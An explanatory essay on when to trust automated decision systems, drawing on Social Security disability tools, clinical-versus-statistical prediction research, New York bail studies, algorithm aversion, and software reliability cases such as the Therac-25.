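# Letting Algorithms Make Consequential Decisions: When to Distrust the Code and When to Trust It

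## What it means to let code decide

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces the score or recommendation the decision is based on. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, insurers use them to set premiums, and public agencies use them to award benefits, plan home care and flag claims that look fraudulent. These decisions are consequential, meaning they change someone's finances, liberty, health, care or legal position. The software ranges from a few lines of arithmetic to language models, the programs that chatbots use to produce text in response to instructions.

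A disability claim in the United States shows the parts. A woman with end-stage kidney disease can no longer work and applies to the Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that runs the benefit. Her application form supplies the data. A statistical model, which the agency built from millions of earlier application forms, uses the data to score how likely her claim is to succeed. If the score clears a threshold, her file moves to the front of the queue. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists this process in its inventory of AI systems as Quick Disability Determinations. In *Statement of Arthur R. Spencer, Associate Commissioner for Disability Programs*, Spencer (2013) told Congress that the claims it selects include those for kidney failure, certain cancers and babies of low birth weight.

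People choose the threshold rather than deriving it from the data. A lower threshold gives more sick people a quick answer but also lets more doubtful claims onto the fast track. A claim that scores below it goes into the ordinary queue for an examiner to decide, so a mistakenly low score delays the claimant's answer. If the agency used the same score to refuse claims, the same mistake would deny her the income.

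### How far the delegation goes

Code informs when it gives material to a person who then makes the judgment. For example, the Social Security Administration (SSA) has a tool for medical records called Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation, which it plans to enhance with federal modernization money, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. Code recommends when it proposes a decision. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for instance, has a Risk Classification Assessment that recommends whether to detain someone.

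Further along, the code's output takes effect unless a person steps in to prevent it. A benefits system works this way if it suspends a payment on a set date unless a caseworker cancels the suspension. At the far end, code decides alone, as when an online lender's software refuses an application that no employee ever sees.

How far a system has taken over decisions depends less on its official description than on how easily staff can override it by making a decision that differs from its output. If caseworkers accept 99 out of 100 recommendations because they have four minutes per file, the recommendation is close to being the decision. Designers can also limit in advance which options the system can recommend. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk tool could produce, and cites an estimate that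 the change cut releases by half, even though the tool still only made recommendations.

### A tool that never formally decided

Social Security's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, had a subtler influence. State examiners make the first decision on a disability claim by working through five steps in order. Is the claimant working? Is the impairment severe? Does it match or equal an entry in the official list of disabling conditions? If not, can the claimant still do her old job, or any other? eCAT took examiners through those steps screen by screen, and the questions that followed the first step depended on whether the examiner had entered that the claimant was working. It then produced a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation, which set out the grounds for allowing or denying the claim. By 2013 the agency required its state decision makers to use the tool, as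 Spencer told Congress.

The examiner still decided, but Talbert argues that the screens determined which lines of reasoning an examiner could easily follow, and so which ones reached the file that judges later read. His example is a software update that stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using one of the agency's vocational rules to direct a decision. These rules combine age, education, work history and remaining capacity to work, and some combinations dictate the result. The agency changed the program but not the regulation. American agencies must usually announce a binding rule and invite comment before adopting it, and Talbert thinks some software changes deserve the same treatment. An agency could reply that it was only stopping a known mistake, as "inadvertently" suggests, and that organizing an examiner's work is procedure rather than policy. Talbert himself considers the ICE case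 stronger, because the change there removed an outcome from the options.

*The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2011) provides some evidence on whether eCAT changed decisions. Auditors sampled 500 claims that examiners had been able to decide without a medical consultant's sign-off. Examiners allowed 39.1 percent of the 366 claims they processed with eCAT and 50.0 percent of the 134 they processed without it. Most of the gap comes from the last two steps, where the examiner judges what work a person can still do. About 21 percent of the eCAT claims were allowed at those steps, compared with 30 percent of the others. The shares allowed through the list of conditions were almost equal, at 18 percent with eCAT and 19 percent without. If a tool that structures reasoning affects decisions, one would expect to see the effect in the steps that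 require the most judgement.

The comparison is still weak. Nobody assigned claims to the tool at random, and examiners could work without it. The auditors found the two groups similar, but the median claimant was 49 in one and 51 in the other, and the vocational rules become more generous at 50. With samples of this size, a standard calculation gives a range of about 1 to 21 percentage points for the true gap. The auditors also did not assess whether any of the decisions were correct. They counted the lower rate in eCAT's favour because it was closer to the national average of 35.7 percent, which is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. In a separate sample of appeals, mostly from Virginia and Connecticut, judges allowed 73.4 percent of the claims that had gone through eCAT and 65.1 percent of those that had not. The tool may have produced more wrong refusals, or better paperwork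 may have made wrong refusals easier to spot. Chance could also just about account for the difference.

eCAT also did some plain good. The same auditors checked whether examiners had dealt with four policy points wherever they applied, such as the credibility of a claimant's account of her symptoms. They found eleven gaps in the claims processed without the tool and none in those processed with it. Of 52 judges and attorney advisers who answered a survey, 28 called the new document an improvement and 11 did not. One reported that judges now gave the examiners' opinions more weight because the reasons were there to read. Another complained of a "cookie-cutter approach" that made quick answers too easy.

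The document did not always record how the examiner had reasoned, although both comments assume it did. At one state agency, auditors learned that several offices had never received the standard training. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), most examiners there decided the claim first and filled in the screens afterwards, and the resulting explanation did not always contain the whole rationale. This is evidence against the strongest version of Talbert's claim, because those examiners were not reasoning inside the software. It also makes the record harder to trust, since a judge reading the five-step explanation could not tell whether the examiner had decided the claim before or after working through the steps.

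Talbert's description of eCAT as a current requirement is out of date. According to a September 2024 archive note on the Social Security Administration's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, eCAT no longer exists and DCPS has fully replaced the old systems. Examiners must still produce a standard explanation under the agency's *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026), so the point about screens and records now applies to DCPS.

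### Three kinds of code

Fixed rules are code written from a law or policy. The first of the five disability steps is one example. In 2011 the agency counted a claimant as working if she was not blind and her countable earnings averaged more than $1,000 a month, and it would then refuse her claim whatever her illness. To check such code, a reviewer compares it with the legal text and tests invented cases on either side of every limit, such as monthly earnings of $999 and $1,001. An error is unambiguous once someone finds it, and it will have affected everyone in the same position.

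Statistical models are different because there is no text to check them against. Analysts fit them to past cases, and the output is a likelihood. If the kidney patient's claim scores 90 percent and then fails, that alone does not prove the model wrong, since about one in ten claims with that score should fail. Checking the model requires many cases with known outcomes that the analysts did not use to build it. The results of that check can become outdated because of drift, a change in the world or in the people applying that can make a model less accurate than it was when new. This is why SSA keeps refitting the model behind its fast lane to recent applicants.

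Language models work from instructions in ordinary words, and an agent is a language model that can act, for example by opening files, sending letters or changing records. Neither of the earlier checks is enough for these systems. A reviewer cannot trace every branch of an instruction as she can with a written rule, and the system may give a different answer for the same file on a second run, or after a rewording that no human reader would think important. Testers therefore have to run the system many times on the actual task, vary the wording, and compare each factual statement in the output with the file. They also have to limit what an agent can do, because a wrong action may take effect before anyone reads about it.

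American bank regulators now draw roughly these lines. In April 2026 three agencies issued new guidance on model risk, the danger of loss from relying on a faulty model. National banks received it as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced a 2011 framework and withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The guidance mainly covers statistical models. It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules, as the personal blog My Daily Executive interprets it in *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), presumably because a bank can verify those without statistics. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving" in a sentence quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves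 many questions unanswered*. Banks must still manage those AI tools under their general duties, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, but without the detailed guidance that covers a credit score.

Working systems often combine fixed rules, statistical models and language models. A fixed rule usually applies a threshold to a statistical score, and the data behind the score may come from documents that a language model summarized. Each part needs its own check, and so do the connections between them, because a good score can be paired with a threshold that someone set for a different population.

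### Too much trust and too little

The vocabulary for trust in automation comes largely from research on cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) defines "misuse" as relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it distort their decisions, and "disuse" as neglecting or underusing it. The paper traces disuse mainly to false alarms, which are common when designers set an alarm without regard to the base rate, the share of all examined cases that are real targets. If one benefit claim in a hundred is fraudulent, even a fairly good detector may flag mostly honest people, and an investigator who has looked into twenty false alerts will open the next one slowly or not at all. The paper uses a third term, "abuse", for when managers and designers automate a task without considering how it affects the people who still work alongside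 the system.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, notes that research had found operators often both misuse and disuse automation. A campaign to make staff more sceptical, or more trusting, can therefore correct one fault while worsening the other. Algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm that would do better than the human alternative, is a form of disuse.

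Automation bias is a form of misuse. It is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even against other evidence, and it leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice. For example, a system reports that a disability claimant has earnings over the limit, and the examiner refuses the claim although payslips in the file show that the money was back pay for work done before the illness. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the fast-track model gives a dying man's claim a low score, and a clerk leaves it in the ordinary queue even though the hospital's letter is attached.

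Removing the system would eliminate both kinds of error but bring back whatever errors it had been preventing. The experiment in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* gave people identical tasks with and without an automated aid. The aid itself caused omission errors, which rules out general complacency at work as the explanation. When the aid did not fail, though, people who had it did modestly better than those who did not. Whether they did better overall would depend on how often the aid failed and how much harm each miss did.

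### What to ask of a particular decision

Anyone choosing whether to let code decide, or judging someone else's choice, therefore needs to know whether the code, the person or some combination of the two makes the fewest and least harmful errors in that decision. They also need to know whether those errors can be found and corrected.

The eCAT audits show how easily an organization can collect plenty of evidence and still leave the first half unanswered. The auditors measured speed, consistency, completeness and judges' satisfaction. They also compared allowance rates, which differed by eleven points, but they did not establish which group of claimants had received the right decision more often. The agency's own quality reviewers had examined that in one state office in 2008 and found no significant change.

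The arrangements for finding and correcting errors around the tool were lopsided. The law required SSA to review at least half of the disability insurance claims that state examiners allowed, before the decisions became final, so the agency had a fair chance of catching a wrongful award. For refusals, Spencer described reviews of samples and the claimant's right to appeal, first to the state office again, then to an administrative law judge, an appeals council, and finally a federal court. A person wrongly refused usually had to discover the mistake herself and appeal, and in 2010 an appeal to a judge took 426 days on average.

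## Compare the code with the people who decide now

Since the 1920s, psychologists have compared predictions that professionals make in their jobs with a formula's predictions about the same people, then checked later which were right more often. The eCAT audits lacked this comparison. Most of the predictions studied were simpler than predicting disability, but the results are the best argument against distrusting code on principle.

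### Formulas against clinicians

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first such test to the Illinois parole board in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences. He counted the facts that experts considered favourable, weighting them equally. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts, and Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces the scores of two of them. Their forecasts of success on parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the count. Their forecasts of failure were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the count. If the board had followed the first psychiatrist's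 forecasts of failure, most of the people it kept in prison would have done well on parole. The psychiatrists also made no forecast in an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered this and similar studies in 1954 in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By clinical prediction he meant a person judging the evidence, and by statistical prediction he meant combining it with a fixed rule, so that any two clerks would get the same answer. Meehl had 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. He thought it was too early for a sweeping conclusion, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from a severe mental illness, and he knew little about how skilled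 the clinicians were.

One of his examples was a study of 162 new students at Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation to predict first-term grades. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. For men, the clerk's predictions correlated .45 with actual grades and the counsellors' .35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For women the figures were .70 and .69. With so few students, the gap for men may be due to chance, but the extra tests and the interview did not make the counsellors more accurate than the clerk.

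Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled 136 studies of medical and behavioural predictions in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). In a count that Grove and Meehl had already published, formulas won 64 studies (47 percent), clinicians won 8 (6 percent), and the other 64 were close to ties. A method won only if it was more accurate by a margin large enough to matter, for example 60 percent correct against 50. Other analyses of the same studies in the 2000 paper gave formulas a clear win in 33 to 47 percent and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent.

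About half the studies found no real difference between formulas and experts, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. But a tie favors the formula if it is much cheaper to use. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no field, profession or method in common, so they don't show where human judgment is safer. Training and experience made little or no difference to how clinicians fared against the formulas.

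### A formula anyone can compute

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the formulas could outperform people without clever statistics that few offices could reproduce. His main example was admission to the graduate psychology programme at the University of Oregon, with three predictors: the score on a standard entrance test (the GRE), the undergraduate grade average, and a rating from 1 to 6 of how selective the applicant's college was.

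The whole method is to standardise each applicant's three numbers, add them up and rank applicants by the total. The numbers have to be standardised first because test scores, grade averages and college selectivity ratings are on different scales. This means subtracting the average for all applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely applicants spread around the average. Suppose test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 50, grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and selectivity averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. An applicant with a test score of 750, a grade average of 3.3 and a college rated 4 gets +2, −1 and +1, which adds up to 2. Another with 680, 3.7 and a college rated 3 gets +0.6, +1 and 0, which adds up to 1.6, so the first applicant ranks higher.

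At Oregon, this sum had a correlation of .48 with the ratings that professors later gave the students, compared with .19 for the admissions committee's judgments. When Dawes fitted the weights statistically on half the students and tested them on the other half, the correlation was only .38, because weights fitted to small samples partly reflect chance patterns. He estimated that an analyst needs 15 or 20 past cases for each predictor before fitted weights do better than equal ones.

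The table shows correlations between prediction and outcome for four of the comparisons Dawes reported. The "model of the judges" is a formula fitted to the judges' past answers.

| What was predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
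| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Even random weights beat the judges, provided each predictor counted in the right direction, because formulas with quite different weights give similar rankings. If two predictors are unrelated, a score that doubles the first and a score that doubles the second still have a correlation of .80. Fitted weights did better on the psychiatric patients, where the sample was large, so an agency with millions of records should not settle for equal weights.

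Two sets of weights can produce similar rankings overall but put individual applicants in different places. If the grade average counts double in the invented example, the first applicant's score drops to 1 and the second's rises to 2.6, so they swap places. An applicant near the cut-off can fairly ask who chose the weights, even when the choice barely affects overall accuracy.

The figure for the committee is also less reliable than it looks. It is based on only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale changed from year to year, and a standard calculation puts the true correlation anywhere from about −.24 to .56. The other rows are based on more cases and support Dawes better.

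### Why the formula wins

Unlike people, a formula weighs the same facts the same way every time. The "model of the judges" column gives an idea of how much accuracy people lose by being inconsistent. The model uses only the judge's own apparent policy, averaged over many answers, yet it predicted better than the judge in every row. This is presumably because averaging removed the effects of tiredness, the previous case and whatever else shifted the answer that day. Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, so the gain came from applying a policy consistently rather than from any subtlety in it.

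People are much better at deciding what to look for than at combining what they find. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes describes, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. They recorded specific features and then rated overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but the features did once a statistical model combined them. Dawes concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and a formula should do only the adding.

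People also differ from one another. Pollock quotes a study in Meehl's book in which three skilled readers of case files rated specific factors reliably, but their predictions of the outcome from the same files were worthless and did not agree. In public decisions, such disagreement makes the result depend partly on who decides the case. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, a study of judicial inconsistency, draws on half a million asylum decisions by 441 US judges and suggests testing how well a program can forecast a ruling before the judge hears the case. An accurate early forecast can be a sign of bias but does not prove it, because some claims are strong or weak on paper.

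### Bail in New York

Many of the older studies were small, and few involved decisions on the scale of a court system. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with judges at bail hearings in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The study used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the researchers trained the model to predict that risk from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

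They then faced the problem of selective labels, which is that outcomes are visible only for the people a judge released. If the model would release a man whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have come back to court. He may look like released defendants on paper but be riskier, because the judge saw something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. Dawes's Oregon data had the same problem, since applicants the committee rejected never received faculty ratings.

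Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges who release different shares of defendants but are assigned cases almost at random. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one 80, though their defendants are alike on average. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 10 the model scores as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. Everyone in both groups was released, so the researchers don't have to guess any outcomes. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model's selection was better than the strict judge's.

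This method can test only which additional defendants to jail. To estimate the effect of replacing judges entirely, the researchers also had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, and to check how much the result depended on that assumption. In their simulation, releasing defendants starting with those with the lowest predicted risk cut missed court appearances (which the paper calls "crime") by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed appearances. The researchers also found reductions in other categories, including violent crime, and could get the gains while reducing racial disparities.

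Researchers are still working on the evaluation problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for estimating a system's performance under selective labels, which they tried in a criminal justice setting.

These results come from a simulation, which assumes that the model's ranking decides who goes home. In real courts, the score goes to a judge, who may ignore it or lean on it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to the recommendation shielding judges from blame if a released defendant was later arrested for violence. Such an effect depends on how officials word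 the recommendation and where they set the threshold, and simulations on old records don't include it. Overrides also matter, since *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

A good result for one model does not carry over to another. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

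### What the experts were not allowed to do

Most of the studies gave professionals the information they use in real work, although professionals often object that these contests deny it to them. Grove and Meehl found that in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had everything the formula used and more, and that no study gave the formula more information than the clinicians. The Minnesota counsellors even met the students. The clinicians' extra information could have explained a win, but it cannot explain why they lost or tied.

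A narrower version of the objection is stronger. Dawes limited his claim to comparisons where the person and the formula use the same facts, already in a form that can be coded. But much skilled work is gathering the facts. A disability examiner who finds a gap in the medical record can phone the hospital, and a doctor can order another test or wait a week. Grove's team left out some studies in which clinicians could reserve judgment while the formula had to answer every time. This was fair as a test of prediction, because the clinicians could otherwise have skipped the hard cases, but it excluded an option that is valuable in practice.

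Formulas have a less impressive record in medical diagnosis, where doctors gather much of the evidence themselves. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that the rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgment. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses than doctors and correctly cleared more patients who didn't have the disease. Usually a rule did better on one measure and worse on the other. The review covered few studies, and they tested rules on their own rather than as an aid to doctors. Even so, the result is a reason to compare formulas with doctors before assuming that findings about parole or student grades apply to diagnosis.

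Another common complaint is that statistics describe groups, while the professional deals with a unique person. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner forced to fire one of two revolvers at himself. One has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. He will fire only once, but he still has every reason to care about the odds. Grove and Meehl concede that choosing the right group is difficult, because the same patient belongs to many groups with different rates.

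### Higher standards for machines

People often reject a formula even when it predicts better than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants predicted outcomes such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and their results were less willing to bet on the model, even when they had just seen it outperform the human. They lost more trust in the model than in the human after similar mistakes.

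The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* reports a later explanation from Dietvorst and Bharti. Across nine studies, people cared much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a nearly perfect one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a worse one. Suppose a formula is always off by 15 points, while an expert is exactly right half the time and off by 40 the other half. The expert's average error is 20, yet many people would choose the expert for the chance of a perfect answer. If this is right, better models will not end the aversion where outcomes depend partly on luck, because no model will be nearly perfect there.

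Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. People moved further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

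The two sets of experiments are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Dietvorst's had. A manager introducing a scoring system could therefore see staff rely on it too readily in the first month and drop it after the first embarrassing case, even though its accuracy had not changed. The finding about professionals is more awkward because an agency would ask them to judge whether a system is good enough.

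In *Robophobia*, Woods argues that law and policy make the same mistake. Patients in several studies preferred a human doctor even when researchers told them the machine was more effective. Arizona's governor ended Uber's self-driving tests after one pedestrian's death, but announced no comparable change in response to the roughly one thousand people human drivers killed on the state's roads that year. Woods thinks people should compare a flawed algorithm with current practice before deciding whether to use it.

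That principle is sound, but one of Woods's own examples does not meet it. He compares Tesla's report of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features on with a national figure of one per 492,000 miles, and concludes that the cars crash seven times less. But drivers mostly use those features on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer, and the company and the government count crashes differently. Woods accepts that people sometimes rely too much on machines and that poorly designed algorithms can worsen discrimination. It is also reasonable to want code to do somewhat better than people, because one fault in it affects every similar case, while a careless examiner affects only her own.

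### Measuring the human baseline

An agency can avoid Woods's problem by testing its own staff and the proposed code together before it buys anything. It could do this, for example, when considering whether a model should decide a certain kind of benefit claim.

The comparison should use a few hundred claims drawn at random from the real caseload, including claims that staff refused but excluding any that the analysts used to build the model. Ordinary examiners should decide them in the time they normally get. Each examiner should also receive some files twice, several weeks apart, without being told. These repeats give a minimum human error rate before anyone has worked out the correct answers. If an examiner reverses herself on 10 percent of them, at least 5 percent of her decisions on those files must be wrong, because one of the two answers was wrong each time.

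The examiners and the model should both start from the file as it stood on the day of the decision. If examiners normally phone claimants or request records, they should do so in the test and write down what they learn. The analysts can then run the model again with those facts. If it improves a lot, the examiners' advantage was in gathering information, and the agency can keep them to gather it and use the model to weigh it.

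The correct answer has to come from people who have seen neither prediction. Grove and Meehl suspected that in one early study of electroshock treatment, the hospital's ratings of who recovered were not independent of its psychiatrists' forecasts, which would have made the psychiatrists look better than they were. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, passes on a similar warning about another of Dawes's formulas, which predicts a couple's happiness from how often they have sex minus how often they argue. Researchers should ask about happiness first, because counting their arguments may change a couple's answer, and one woman decided to file for divorce after doing the count.

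Then the agency counts errors by type. Suppose the examiners and the model disagree on 60 of 400 claims, and the model is right on 40 of those 60. Only the disagreements can show which is better. If each were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance a little over one time in a hundred. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 would happen about one time in four, so that result would be weak evidence.

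Suppose the examiners made 25 wrongful refusals and 35 wrongful awards, while the model made 30 wrongful refusals and 10 wrongful awards. The model made a third fewer errors but refused more people who qualified. Their errors do equal harm in total if one wrongful refusal is as harmful as five wrongful awards. If the agency thinks a wrongful refusal is worse than that, it should keep its examiners on these claims, or change the model's threshold to refuse fewer people and repeat the test on new files.

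## Weigh the engineers' reasons for distrust

A trial on 400 claims can show whether examiners or a model make fewer errors overall. But if a fault affects one claim in 5,000, the trial has only about an 8 percent chance of including a claim that triggers it. People who build software are familiar with such faults, and some of them have argued against letting code decide at all. They also object that nobody can punish a program and that often nobody can explain its answer. A record of accurate predictions doesn't resolve any of these objections.

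### What a passed test proves

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he had just resigned from a panel advising the US government on missile defence. The planned system was to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, and its software would have to tell warheads from decoys and aim the weapons. Parnas had spent years working on software for military aircraft, and he thought nobody would ever have good reason to trust this software.

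Part of Parnas's case applies to all software. If a bridge holds ten tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it holds nine, because small changes in load produce small changes in stress. Programs don't behave so smoothly. One that handles monthly earnings of $999 and $1,001 correctly may fail at $1,000, or only for claimants born on 29 February. A large program also has too many possible states to test them all. Parnas wrote that companies release software once new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy management, and that it becomes reliable only through use and correction. Engineers couldn't test a missile shield realistically before its first war, and they wouldn't have time to correct it during the war.

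A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply to Parnas, points out that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex program. Parnas's objection was more practical: the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines and showed only that a program met its specification, the written statement of what it should do. Proofs have since covered larger programs, but the specification can still be wrong. Suppose a benefits agency specifies that the program must refuse anyone with earnings over $1,000 and forgets to exclude back pay. A program that wrongly refuses people because of back pay would meet that specification, so the proof would not reveal the error.

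Parnas said his conclusions depended on features specific to missile defence, most of which ordinary lending or benefits software lacks. An agency can run the program on old cases, start with one office and correct errors as they appear. But his explanation of why tests miss faults still applies to such software.

### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses by a radiotherapy machine between June 1985 and January 1987. The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam at a target, and this beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode.

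In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and started the treatment. The radiation machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, one after another, and the program checked for edits only while it set the first. She typed so fast that the program missed her correction. The turntable went to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray strength. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180 and died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same fault gave another man at Tyler a fatal overdose.

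The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis because it assumed that extensive testing had reduced them. It also put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving any justification.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began practising on one, and a physicist traced this to the way they edited entries. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. AECL had left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those too.

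### How many tests are enough

The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before the first accident there. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the arithmetic for judging such a record. Suppose a program fails at random on one case in 10,000. It has a 0.9999 chance of handling any single case correctly, so its chance of handling 30,000 in a row is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5 percent. A tester who sees 30,000 cases without a failure can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the program's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. For 99 percent confidence, she needs 46,000 failure-free cases.

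As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, or three times the number in the claim. By that rule, 500 patients without an accident support only a claim of fewer than about 1 failure in 167. If one failure occurs during testing, the tester needs about 47,000 cases to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

Some reliability requirements are too strict to verify by testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a common requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would mean running one computer without failure for about 340,000 years. Continued debugging is not enough either, because the bugs that cause the most failures usually turn up first and later fixes tend to help less. When one command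 and control system was tested, running the program nearly twelve times as long made it less than four times as reliable.

The arithmetic also holds only if test cases come in the same mix as real ones. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it after the second accident by working through the steps with the operator and practising until he could type as fast as she did. Thirty thousand tests by slow typists would have missed the fault. The mix had also changed over time, as operators became faster with experience. A benefits program that passes its tests on claims from people with steady jobs could fail in the same way when more claimants have irregular earnings.

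Ladkin adds that the testers must detect every failure, so an agency cannot count years of operation without reported errors as successful tests. A wrongly refused claimant who never appeals looks the same in its records as one it rightly refused.

Most consequential decisions, though, don't require the reliability of an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons fail fairly often. If examiners get one claim in 20 wrong, testing the code on a few hundred well-chosen claims may be enough to show that it does better. The agency needs to test tens of thousands only if it wants to show that a disastrous error, such as cutting off a family's whole income, occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims. If it can't test that many, it needs a separate safeguard against that error, as the Therac-20 had.

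### The same mistake every time

A program that mishandles back pay does so for everyone who has it. Suppose two offices each decide 100,000 claims and wrongly refuse 4 percent of them, or 4,000 people. In one office, examiners make scattered mistakes. In the other, a program wrongly refuses everyone with back pay. If the examiners' mistakes are independent, a second examiner would wrongly refuse only about 160 of the first office's 4,000 again, while the program would refuse all of the second office's 4,000 however often they applied.

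In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, a 2024 law review essay, Solove and Matsumi apply this reasoning to bias. They argue that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias, and that algorithms spread bias more widely because they decide many cases in the same way. A job applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another employer, but that is little help if every employer uses the same program.

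On the other hand, uniform errors are easier to fix. Once an auditor notices the back-pay fault, she can search the records to find all 4,000 people affected, and one correction protects everyone who applies later. The other office would have to decide all its claims again to find its 4,000 scattered mistakes. Examiners' mistakes are also less independent than the example assumes, because colleagues share training, guidance and, as with eCAT, software screens.

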